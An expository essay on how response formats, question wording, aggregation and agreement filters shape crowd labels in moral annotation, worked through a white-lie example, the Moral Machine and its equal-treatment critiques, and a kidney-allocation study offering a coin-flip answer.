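# How response format and question wording shape crowd labels in moral annotation

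## How a crowd's moral judgments become a label

In moral annotation, several people judge the same short description of conduct, and researchers reduce their answers to a single verdict, often just "wrong" or "not wrong". Machine-learning researchers use collections of these verdicts to train models that predict moral judgments and to test whether a language model's judgments match people's. Two well-known examples are the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels.

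*Annotators* judge descriptions, called *items*, and the verdict that researchers store with an item is its *label*. An *annotation protocol* is the set of rules for collecting the judgments and reducing them to a label: which items researchers choose, how they word the question, which answers they allow, how they combine the answers and which items they discard. Survey researchers have long treated an answer as a product of both the respondent and the questionnaire, because experiments show that the form of a question can change the answers. The *Measurement* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook of social research, describes one such experiment, in which about 60% of respondents blamed individuals more than social conditions for crime when the question took one form, and about 60% blamed social conditions more when it took another.

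A crowd label describes the moral judgments of a particular group of people. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting what judgments a given population would make from deriving a judgment from the principles of a moral theory. Annotation supplies evidence only for the prediction. If most annotators call a lie wrong, that doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Some dataset builders accept this explicitly. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), for example, treats its majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Even a label used this way is supposed to report what the annotators thought, and the annotation protocol can make that report inaccurate.

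### One item, five stages

Suppose ten annotators read about someone who tells a white lie, claiming to be ill so they can skip a host's party, and suppose we know what each annotator thinks. Two think the lie is wrong, three think it is acceptable, and five think it depends but lean towards wrong. Ten other annotators might think differently, so we keep these ten fixed and vary only the protocol.

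The protocol already affects the label when the researchers choose and write the item. They may decide how much of the story to tell, such as whether the party is a colleague's drinks or a sister's wedding, and whether the liar is bored or having a panic attack. The five who think it depends probably want to know these details, and supplying them may turn a contested item into an easy one. Or the researchers may prefer items about unprovoked assault, on which the ten would agree however they were asked. An item can also rule out answers by what it stipulates. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes the trolley problem, in which a bystander may let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one, and has "two (and only two) options".

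The researchers next word the question. They choose a moral word and a *polarity*, which is whether to ask about the negative verdict ("is it wrong?") or the positive one ("is it acceptable?"). They also write the guidelines at this stage. If the guidelines said to count every lie as wrong, all ten annotators would agree, but their labels would show little except whether they had read the instruction. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that high agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, which is easy to do when the scheme is oversimplified.

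Then the researchers choose the *response format*, the set of answers an annotator may give. In a *forced choice*, the annotator must pick one of the listed verdicts and cannot decline or say that both are reasonable. A *graded scale* records how wrong or acceptable the conduct seems and which side it falls on. An *indecision option* is any listed answer that takes neither side, such as "it depends" or "flip a coin". Some researchers also ask for the annotator's *response set*, every answer she considers reasonable, and some ask for a *rationale*, the reason for her verdict.

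Short lists of answers are quick for annotators to use and easy for researchers to count. They may also look more reliable. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a paper on image labelling, uses yes/no questions partly because earlier work reports that raters agree more on them than on graded scales. In moral annotation, higher agreement is a doubtful reason to choose a short list, because it might come from the annotators' views or from having fewer answers to choose from.

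*Aggregation* is the rule that turns many answers into one label. The *majority label* is the answer that more than half of the annotators gave. The *mean rating* is the average of the ratings on a graded scale. Researchers can also keep the share that each answer received, which machine-learning researchers call *soft aggregation*. *Hard aggregation* keeps only the most common answer.

Finally, many protocols use an *agreement filter*, which drops items on which too few annotators gave the same answer. If the threshold is eight in ten, the filter removes an item with a 7–3 split, so people who later train a model on the dataset never see that item.

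### Measuring agreement

The *agreement rate* on an item is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer. With $N$ annotators, of whom $n_j$ chose answer $j$, the formula that James gives is

$$P = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_j n_j(n_j-1).$$

The agreement rate is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. Agreement filters usually use a cruder figure, the share of annotators who chose the most common label. For a 7–3 split, that share is 70%, but the agreement rate is only 53%.

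Raw agreement flatters a dataset when one answer is much more common than the others. Imagine two annotators who never read the items and each answer "wrong" nine times in ten at random. They will match on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of the items. This is why *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls raw agreement uninterpretable without a chance baseline. A *chance-corrected agreement statistic* supplies one: it measures how far the observed agreement exceeds the agreement that chance alone would give, as a fraction of the greatest excess possible. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

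$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two sleepwalkers above. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing answers and can treat neighbouring grades on a scale as a small disagreement instead of a complete one.

Kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement from the proportions of answers across a whole dataset, so they are of little use for a single item. An older and simpler coefficient, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's $S$, assumes that a guesser would pick each available answer equally often. This assumption is crude, but it lets us isolate the effect of the number of available answers.

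### The white lie, three ways

In a forced choice, the ten annotators must answer "wrong" or "acceptable". The two who think the lie is wrong choose "wrong", the three who think it is acceptable choose "acceptable", and the five who think it depends choose the answer they lean toward. All five lean toward "wrong", so the count is 7 to 3 and the label is "wrong".

If the list also includes "it depends", the five choose it, and the count becomes 2 for "wrong", 5 for "it depends" and 3 for "acceptable". "It depends" is the most common answer, but exactly half the votes is not a majority. Some protocols would stop there and record that the item has no majority label.

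A researcher who needs a two-way label may instead treat "it depends" as a non-answer and drop it, which leaves 3 votes for "acceptable" and 2 for "wrong". The same ten people, with the same opinions, have now produced both possible labels for the lie.

| Protocol | Wrong | It depends | Acceptable | Most common answer | Agreement rate | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 7 | not offered | 3 | wrong | 0.53 | 0.07 |
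| "It depends" offered | 2 | 5 | 3 | it depends | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| "It depends" offered, then dropped | 2 | dropped | 3 | acceptable | 0.40 | −0.20 |

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) drops such answers. It takes its labels from Reddit comments in which users judge each other's conflicts, and it excludes comments that ask for more information. It also merges four verdicts into two, so that "everyone is at fault" counts as a verdict against the person who posted and "no one is at fault" as a verdict in their favour. This may be reasonable in a study that needs two sides to compare, but "I would need to know more" is still an answer. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) likewise counts "unclear" as an explicit statement that the annotator could not make the judgment, not as a gap in the data.

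The agreement rate rises from 0.31 to 0.53 when "it depends" is removed from the list, but two people who answer at random also match more often with two options than with three. The $S$ column corrects for this, and most of the gain disappears. Researchers who compare formats with different numbers of answers therefore need to convert them into common terms first. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares two ways of judging images, converts each annotator's ratings into wins, ties and losses before comparing them with direct preferences. Ten annotators is also a very small sample. Even if people in general were evenly divided on the lie, a group of ten would split 7–3 or more unevenly about one time in three.

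The forced choice seems defensible here because it shows that the five undecided annotators lean towards "wrong", which the version with "it depends" hides. Dropping the "it depends" answers is the worst of the three protocols because it discards both the indecision and the lean. A better form would record both. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) asks its annotators for a best label and, separately, for a yes or no on whether the case is ambiguous. On such a form, the white lie would come out as 7 to 3 for "wrong", with five annotators reporting ambiguity.

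Without the extra question, nobody can recover the indecision afterwards. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove this for forced choices in general, and the white lie shows how the argument goes. Suppose that the five who think it depends regard both verdicts as reasonable. Let $w$ be the share of annotators who find only "wrong" reasonable, $b$ the share who find both verdicts reasonable, and $f$ the fraction of this undecided group who pick "wrong" when they have to pick. The share of "wrong" answers in a forced choice is then

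$$w + f\,b.$$

For our ten this is $0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. A crowd of seven convinced objectors and three convinced defenders also gives 0.7, with $b = 0$. So does a crowd with four objectors, six undecided people who split evenly, and no convinced defenders ($0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6$). The researcher cannot tell from 0.7 which crowd produced it, even if no annotator makes a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues show that the ambiguity goes away only if every possible response set has its own answer on the list, for instance if the list includes "maybe" and the instructions tell annotators to choose it whenever they find both verdicts reasonable. If we ask our ten for response sets, seven find "wrong" reasonable and eight find "acceptable" reasonable.

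### Manufactured consensus

*Manufactured consensus* is agreement in the labels that exceeds what the same people would show in a format that let them say more. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, uses the phrase in a broader attack on the idea of "ground truth". It criticizes projects for reaching high agreement scores by eliminating divergent annotators or labels, then treating those scores as a measure of data quality. The narrower definition is useful because it can be tested on a given dataset. If annotators agree just as much when they have more options, the consensus was not manufactured.

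A protocol can make annotators appear to agree by hiding their indecision. If a forced-choice question doesn't offer "it depends", five hesitant people can end up giving the same answer as two convinced ones, and all seven are counted as agreeing. Aggregation can also hide indecision by discarding "it depends" answers after people have given them.

Discarding strength of judgment can also hide disagreement, even when no one is undecided. Suppose annotators rate the white lie from −3 (entirely acceptable) to +3 (gravely wrong). The two objectors choose +2, the five who lean their way choose +1, and the three defenders choose −1. The mean is +0.6, slightly toward wrong. If the defenders feel strongly and choose −3, the mean is exactly 0. Once the researchers reduce the grades to two sides, both cases become 7 to 3 for "wrong", and people who disagreed about how bad the lie was now count as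 agreeing. The mean can hide disagreement too, since ten annotators who all chose 0 would also give a mean of 0. A graded scale is no substitute for an indecision option, because +1 could mean either "slightly wrong" or "wrong in some versions of the story".

The remaining route, removing contested items, changes the dataset but none of the answers. Suppose a project has 100 items, 60 of them unanimous and 40 split 7–3. The average agreement rate is 0.81. A filter that requires at least eight matching answers out of ten removes the 40 split items, and the rate for the rest is 1. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* says that such figures "describe the retained subset rather than the original annotation problem". A collection of clear cases is fine if it is described as one, but it is a mistake to treat it as a sample of moral questions in general and conclude that people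 mostly agree about them.

Question wording can change the majority label without changing how much annotators agree. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators answer "wrong" when asked "is it wrong?", but 7 of 10 answer "acceptable" when asked "is it acceptable?". The label flips, which may matter a great deal to anyone who trains a model on it, but the agreement rate is 0.53 both times. Wording can also raise agreement, as an instruction to count every lie as wrong would, but a shift in verdicts alone does not show that the protocol created a consensus.

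### What the annotators really think

The white lie example was easy to analyse because it stipulated what the ten people think. Researchers don't have that information about real annotators. They learn annotators' judgments only through some response format, so when they call one protocol distorting, they are relying on the answers that another protocol produced.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), writing about political surveys, propose a model in which most people hold no opinion as specific as the question they are asked. In this model, people are conflicted about most issues and answer from whatever is foremost in their minds at that moment. If judgments about party lies are like this, then "leans towards wrong" may describe how a person responds when pressed for an answer, not necessarily what she believed beforehand.

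The format with more answers is not necessarily the more faithful one. An annotator who would have reached a verdict after ten seconds' thought may tick "it depends" because it is there and saves her time, so the longer list makes her look undecided. An experiment that gives the same item in two formats to the same people, or to two randomly divided halves of a crowd, can show that the format changed the amount of agreement, but not which format came closer to what people think. That takes other evidence, such as whether the people who chose "it depends" can name something it depends on.

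## The Moral Machine with and without an "equal treatment" answer

Researchers, several of them at MIT, put the Moral Machine online in June 2016 to find out how the public wants self-driving cars to behave when a crash will kill someone whatever the car does. The site offered two answers for each accident scene. Two psychologists later asked similar questions with a third answer added, "treat equally", and most people chose it on most questions. For some of the questions, the forced choice did hide what people think, but for others the evidence is much less clear.

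### Nine dimensions, two answers

In every Moral Machine scene, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The user clicks on the outcome she prefers, and she can't decline or answer that it makes no difference. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

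The researchers wanted to know how much nine features of a scene, which they call dimensions, affect the choice. Six are the victims' species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car stays or swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session had thirteen scenes, two for each of the first six dimensions and one drawn entirely at random. In a gender scene, the program put one to five female characters on one side and their male counterparts on the other, so a female doctor was matched with a male doctor. The program also drew the last three dimensions at random for every scene, so the women might be in the car's path or out of it, in the car or on the crossing, and crossing on green or on red. For status, Awad and colleagues analysed only scenes that set homeless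 people against executives.

This recipe allows about 26 million different scenes, so many that most of them probably never came up. The researchers therefore couldn't give each scene a majority label, as a dataset builder would. They used *conjoint analysis*, a method that estimates how much each feature of a package affects people's choices between packages. It works here because of the random draws. Over millions of scenes, women stand in the car's path about as often as men do, and cross on red about as often, so those features can't explain a difference in how often the two sexes survive. The weight of gender is simply that difference:

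$$\Delta = P(\text{spared}\mid\text{women}) - P(\text{spared}\mid\text{men}).$$

In a gender scene, either the women or the men survive, so the probabilities of sparing each add up to 1. If $\Delta$ is the women's probability minus the men's, users spare the women in $(1+\Delta)/2$ of the scenes. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, give the weight of gender as 0.12, which means users spare the women in 56% of the scenes. The largest weights are 0.58 for sparing humans over pets, 0.51 for sparing more lives over fewer and 0.49 for sparing the young over the old.

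The weight respondents gave to age mattered for policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission had ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues concluded that a government that gave children no special status would face a strong backlash if a self-driving car sacrificed children.

A weight measures how far a feature moved choices on average, not how many people cared about it. The weight of 0.49 for age could come from a crowd in which everybody spares the young about three times in four. It could also come from a crowd in which 49% always spare the young, while the other 51% ignore age and decide by the traffic lights or the car's course. That 51% would spare the young half the time by chance, so the overall share would be $0.49 + 0.51 \times 0.5 = 0.745$, which is the share that a weight of 0.49 implies. So even one of the largest weights in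 the experiment is compatible with a majority who think age shouldn't count.

### The third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine found preferences for inequality because its format gave people almost no way to express a preference for equality. Asking whether a car should kill men or women already assumes that it should treat them differently. In their first study, they randomly assigned 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom to one of two formats. One group chose between two policies, such as killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose a third policy, which in this example was to treat the lives of men and women equally. Both groups answered eight questions, one for each Moral Machine dimension except species.

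When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Paulo and colleagues give the figures for age and number of people from the study's supplement. With these and the gender figures, we can compare agreement in the two formats. In the table, $S$ is again the agreement rate corrected for the number of available answers.

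| Question | Two answers | Three answers | Agreement rate, two → three | $S$, two → three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 0.78 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.94 |
| Young or old | 96.1% save young | 77.3% equal, 22.2% save young | 0.93 → 0.65 | 0.85 → 0.47 |
| More or fewer | 99.6% save more | 60.0% save more, 39.7% equal | 0.99 → 0.52 | 0.98 → 0.28 |

On age and number, the forced choice created a consensus. People were nearly unanimous when they had two answers, but a comparable crowd was divided when it had three. On gender, people agreed more with three answers than with two, and the forced choice produced a label, "save women", that at most 2% of the three-answer group picked. A filter requiring 80% agreement would not have removed any of the three forced-choice labels.

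Bigman and Gray say that their two-answer format reproduced the Moral Machine's results. The direction was the same, but the sizes were very different. Users spared the women in about 56% of gender scenes on the website, against 87.7% in the survey. The likely reason is that a Moral Machine scene usually gives people something else to decide by, such as a red light, whereas the survey question mentions only gender. People who lean slightly towards women, or who have no view but vaguely remember "women and children first", will therefore answer "save women". The survey thus pushed people to choose by gender more strongly than the website did. It clearly shows how a third answer changes responses to a blunt question about policy, but it is less certain that the same answer would have changed choices on the website by as much.

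Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed at least one of three attention checks, as they had said in advance they would. One check asked whether an equal-treatment answer had been available, so it may have removed people who chose another answer without noticing that option. These exclusions can't explain the result for gender, because even if all 647 people had been in the three-answer group and had rejected equal treatment, 64% of that group would still have chosen it.

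In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car considered only what they call structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the question was itself a forced choice between bundles of features. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to favour executives couldn't say so, and would probably have chosen the first car.

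Their best argument is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on the numbers. They ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but they wouldn't have shown that anyone wants cars to act on it. The same distinction matters to dataset builders, because people may give a verdict under pressure that they would refuse to see applied.

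### The missing word

The third answer in the first study didn't mention killing, unlike the other two, so a hurried reader could take it to mean that nobody dies. To rule out this misreading, Bigman and Gray gave 843 Americans a reworded version, in which the car decides whom to kill "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

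In *Reply to*, which *Nature* published with the critique, Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the method of measurement can affect the result, and that their users had no way to state outright that a feature shouldn't count. But they object that an explicit equality answer encourages people to say what sounds respectable, and that its appeal depends on its wording. They say the third answer could just as accurately read "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then choose it. That wording might also put people off for a bad reason, since it sounds as if the car kills both groups. They compared the study that used the original answer with one that used a wording somewhere between these two versions, and found that the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the new wording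 on half of the questions.

The share choosing equal treatment fell from 77.3% to 61.1% for age and from 39.7% to 17.9% for number, but by only five points for gender. So the loaded wording can't explain much of the gender result, but it may explain a good deal of the age result, where another answer also had substantial support.

The drop may have other causes, however. Bigman and Gray recruited their first sample through an online panel in two countries, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited their second through a different panel in one country, without quotas. Nobody randomly assigned people to the two wordings, so the difference between the studies mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the sample. The new wording also changed what the answer meant. On the question about number, a person who believes that every life counts equally might pick "treat equally"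 and expect the car to save three people rather than one, because three lives count for more than one. She would reject the new answer if it has the car disregard the numbers, even though her view hasn't changed.

Awad and colleagues also argue in their reply that Moral Machine users could show indifference through their choices. Every scene varied at least two dimensions, so a user who thought that cars should be blind to age could ignore age and decide by something else. They say that if millions of people had done this, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list. That would follow if nearly everyone had ignored age, but not if only half had, because a large minority who always spare the young can produce the weight that the experiment found.

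Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences in different ways or bring out different parts of a set that is fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled. The second possibility fits Zaller and Feldman's model of survey answers. If it is right, most people have no prior opinion about whom cars should kill for either format to distort.

### Half a million sliders

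The reply's new evidence comes from a part of the Moral Machine that the researchers hadn't yet published. After thirteen scenes, the site asked users to help explain their decisions. Those who agreed saw nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider had a baby on the left and an elderly person on the right, and users who wanted the car to treat them equally could put it in the middle. No text described the midpoint, which avoids the problem of the missing word. A total of 585,531 users, more than 99% of those who saw the page, moved at least one slider.

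On four dimensions, the slider settings were clearly skewed and the most common setting was not equality. Users favoured humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who cross legally. On another four (gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying against swerving), equality was the most common setting. These four had the smallest weights in the original experiment. Status was the only dimension that changed groups, since users had favoured executives over homeless people in the scenes but most often treated them equally on the sliders. The table shows the slider settings, the original weights and the second survey for the dimensions on which all three can be compared.

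| Dimension | Weight in the scenes | Sliders | Equal treatment in the reworded survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | skewed to more lives | 17.9% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | skewed to the young | 61.1% |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.35 | skewed to the lawful | at most 46.9% |
| High status over low | 0.35 | peak at equality | 84.7% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | peak at equality | 88.8% |
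| Women over men | 0.12 | peak at equality | 92.6% |

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. In both formats with a neutral answer, respondents favoured saving more lives, sparing people who follow the law, and ignoring gender, fitness and status. The open dispute is about age, where the slider results match those of the original experiment and the survey results don't.

How much the sliders should count in that dispute depends on their starting positions. The site placed each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the scenes they had just judged, rather than in the middle. A user whose forced choices had favoured the young found the slider already set towards the baby and had to drag it away to answer "equal". On the slider that attracted the fewest changes, only 190,862 of the 585,531 users altered the setting, so about two-thirds of the explicit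 preferences on that dimension were the site's estimates. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This is a better test, but the starting point may still have limited how far users moved the sliders. A user who drags the age slider halfway to the middle counts as having moved it, and still adds to the skew. Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may also have been reluctant to contradict decisions they had made minutes earlier.

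It isn't clear that the sliders measured users' views on policy. In the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues describe them as a way for users to edit a summary of their decisions and so report the "self-perceived importance" of each dimension in those decisions. In the reply, they treat the same settings as preferences about whom the car should save. But a user who knew they had spared the children could honestly leave the age slider near the baby while thinking that a car should ignore age.

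These users also volunteered twice, once when they visited the site and again when they agreed to explain themselves. Awad and colleagues say that their sample was self-selected and probably close to the tech-savvy public interested in driverless cars. Having half a million volunteers makes the random error tiny but does not correct the bias from self-selection. The survey with quotas is far smaller, but it is the better guide to what the American or British public thinks.

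The sliders are most informative where users moved them away from their starting positions. On status, people had favoured executives in the scenes, and the site set the slider to match, but they moved it to the middle. This is hard to attribute to the default or to a wish for consistency, since both would have kept the slider on the executives' side. On age, the settings stayed on the side where the site had put them, which could mean that people want cars to spare the young or merely that they left the slider roughly where they found it.

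### What the car should do instead

Even if the support for equal treatment is sincere, programmers told to treat men and women equally still wouldn't know whether a car heading for a woman should swerve and hit a man instead.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) try to fill this gap by replacing "equality", the answer Bigman proposed in 2020, with impartiality. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they call a choice impartial with respect to some consideration if that consideration has no influence on it. Impartiality rules out one way of deciding but doesn't specify how to decide instead. The car also needs a *decision rule*, and several quite different rules are impartial. If the car always stays on course, it kills the woman because she happens to be in the way. If it chooses at random, each person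 has an even chance. If it alternates, the outcome depends on whom it hit last time. None of these rules takes gender into account, yet someone who understands equal treatment as an equal chance of survival will think the first is unfair to the woman.

The gap is wider in other scenes. If one course kills one person and the other kills three, choosing at random gives the three the same chance of dying as the one. Now suppose the car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. If the car follows a rule of inaction, it kills both. If it follows a rule of saving the most lives, it swerves, but the rule doesn't determine which way. If it chooses at random among all three courses, there is a one-in-three chance that both die needlessly. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first rules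 out staying on course and then chooses at random between swerving left and right.

A small experiment with 102 participants from an online panel tested which rules people like. Each participant judged nine dilemmas: three about age (a child or an elderly person), three about status (a doctor or a homeless person) and three about gender. The first two answers were to run over one person or the other. The third was a rule of inaction, random choice or alternation, depending on the version. In the alternation version of the status dilemma, for example, the car would take turns between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person. Every answer described the killing explicitly.

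Participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. They chose it more often when it meant inaction (76%) than when it meant random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). Support also varied by dilemma, from 90% for gender and 74% for status to 41% for age. The other 59% of answers about age favoured saving the child. The earlier researchers had disagreed about age, and when the third answer specified what the car would do, the result matched the Moral Machine's rather than Bigman and Gray's.

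With 102 people, chance alone could move the figure for age by about ten points, which isn't enough to explain the gap from the 61% and 77% who chose equal treatment for age in 2020. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the framing explains the difference, because the earlier surveys left "equally" undefined. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different samples and were four years apart. A person with no particular attachment to impartiality may still want the car to stay on course because she thinks swerving into someone is worse than failing to avoid someone, so the 76% for inaction probably overstates support for impartiality as such. The instructions also warned participants that the answers might look alike but were not identical, which may have encouraged them to treat the three rules differently.

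Random choice ranked behind inaction here, but other studies suggest that people do find it appealing. According to Paulo and colleagues, De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found that cars which deliberately kill members of one group outrage people more than cars which choose at random, even when the victims come from a group that people don't favour. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) asked students to cancel one person's earnings, cancel two people's earnings, or let a computer choose at random. When the decision was hypothetical, 34.6% of 52 students left it to the computer, and when the losses were real, 46% of 50 did. The groups are too small to show that real money made the difference. Still, many students preferred a random draw, even though it could cancel two people's earnings when they could have chosen to cancel only one person's. When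 72 other students rated these decisions, half gave their highest moral rating to the person who randomized, so choosing at random seems to be more than a way to avoid the question. Coin flips also appeal to people deciding who should receive a kidney.

This makes the 97.9% for equal treatment of men and women harder to interpret. Three annotators could all tick "treat equally" even if one wants the car to stay on course, another wants it to draw lots and the third wants it to alternate. They would agree on the label but might disagree about whom the car should hit in an actual accident. That would also be manufactured consensus by the definition used for the forced choice, but the added answer would have produced it. Paulo and colleagues offered their three rules one at a time, so their results don't show how the 97.9% would divide among them.

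## Kidney allocation with and without a coin flip

The answer "flip a coin" specifies exactly how to decide, unlike "treat equally", but it doesn't reveal why someone would leave the decision to chance. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) offered this answer to one group of people choosing which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared their answers with those of a group who had to name a patient. Forcing a choice hid a great deal of indecision. It also seems to have captured a real leaning, because most of the people who chose the coin flip would probably have picked the same patient as the majority if they had been forced to name one.

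### Fifteen pairs of patients

McElfresh and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They told them that the patient who got the kidney would have an operation that almost always succeeds, and that the other would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. Participants knew each patient's age, number of dependent children, and drinks per day before the diagnosis. Everyone judged the same fifteen pairs in the same order. A group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group, of 62, could also choose "Flip a coin", which appeared between the two patients on the screen. (The paper's appendix gives slightly smaller groups, but only 60 and 62 fit the vote totals.)

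The majority patient in a pair is the one with more votes. In all fifteen pairs, both groups had the same majority patient. The table shows the vote totals and three ways of handling the coin flips. McElfresh and colleagues report only the votes. The percentages, and the estimates and agreement figures that follow, are calculated from those votes.

| Protocol | Majority patient | Other patient | Coin flip | Majority patient's share |
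|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | not offered | 83.4% |
| Coin flip offered and counted | 581 | 74 | 275 | 62.5% |
| Coin flip offered, then split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | split | 77.3% |
| Coin flip offered, then dropped | 581 | 74 | dropped | 88.7% |

Researchers who need a two-way result usually drop undecided answers or give half a vote to each side. Dropping the coin flips assumes that people who flipped would otherwise have voted like those who chose a patient, who gave 88.7% of their votes to the majority patient. Splitting the flips assumes that these people would have divided evenly. When people had to choose a patient, the majority patient received 83.4% of votes, which lies between the results of the two methods, so neither recovers it. McElfresh and colleagues reject both assumptions with a chi-squared test (p < 0.01 for each). However, the test treats the votes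 as independent, and each person cast fifteen, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate.

For the two groups to match, 71% of the coin flips would have to become votes for the majority patients. If the 62 people had faced a forced choice and voted like the 60, those patients would have received 83.4% of the 930 votes, or about 776. They already had 581, so the other 195 would have to come from the 275 coin flips. This calculation solves the white-lie formula $w + fb$ for $f$, with coin flips in place of people who find both answers reasonable.

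The estimate assumes that the groups were comparable, and that people who chose a patient when they could have flipped a coin would have chosen the same patient without that option. Neither assumption is certain. McElfresh and colleagues say they divided participants into two groups, but they don't say the division was random. Chance alone could also move the 71% by about ten points either way, and by more if each person's votes are correlated. The estimate is still a better guess than the 50% that splitting implies or the 88.7% that dropping implies.

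### Where the coin flips fell

The overall figure hides large differences between pairs. The table shows four of the fifteen questions. $S$ is again the corrected agreement rate, and its last entry is based on the average agreement rate over all fifteen questions. The appendix lists 2 coin flips for question 1, but the number would have to be 26 for the group to total 62.

| Question | Forced choice: majority, other | Coin flip offered: majority, other, coin flip | Estimated share of coin flips leaning to the majority patient | $S$, forced → offered |
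|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38, 22 | 31, 5, 26 | 32% | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| 6 | 57, 3 | 55, 0, 7 | 56% | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| 10 | 54, 6 | 22, 5, 35 | 97% | 0.63 → 0.16 |
| 13 | 55, 5 | 29, 4, 29 | 96% | 0.69 → 0.15 |
| All 15 | 751, 149 | 581, 74, 275 | 71% | 0.48 → 0.28 |

The estimates for single questions are rough because each group had only about sixty people, but questions 1 and 10 clearly differ. Many people chose a coin flip on both. On question 1, the forced votes were also fairly divided, as we would expect if people couldn't decide between the patients. On question 10, nine out of ten people chose the same patient when they had to choose, yet more than half of the group offered a coin flip preferred it. Judged by the forced votes alone, question 10 would look like one of the easy ones.

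The forced choice manufactured some of its consensus, by the definition used for the white lie. $S$ was higher with the forced choice than with the coin flip option on eleven of the fifteen questions. An agreement filter would have magnified the difference. At an 80% threshold, ten questions pass on the forced votes, but only two pass when coin flips count as answers. If a researcher drops the coin flips before filtering, eleven pass.

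The label, however, hardly depended on the format. McElfresh and colleagues introduce the experiment with an invented vote in which X beats Y by 10 to 6, but loses by 4 to 5 when seven of the voters can register indecision. No such reversal happened in their data. The coin flip was the most common answer on question 10 and tied for first on question 13, and on the other thirteen questions the most common answer was the same patient in both formats. A dataset builder who forced people to choose would have lost little information about which patient they favour, but would have been badly misled about how firmly they favour that patient.

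### Why someone might flip a coin

Researchers who model preferences often assume that people are undecided only when the options seem about equally good. McElfresh and colleagues present their result as evidence against this assumption. I think it is clearer evidence against a narrower claim, that undecided people pick at random when forced to choose.

People can agree that a small difference favours one patient and still think it too small to decide who gets a kidney. In their ethics statement, McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could.

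People may also flip a coin for reasons that have nothing to do with how close the patients are, and McElfresh and colleagues turn several of these into mathematical models. In each model, a person assigns every patient a *utility*, a number for how strongly that patient's features count in favour of giving them the kidney. She then scores the three possible answers, with some random noise, and gives the answer with the highest score. With the kind of noise the researchers assume, the probability of answer $r$ is

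$$p(r) = \frac{e^{s_r}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two patients and $s_0$ is the score of the coin flip. The models differ in how they set these scores.

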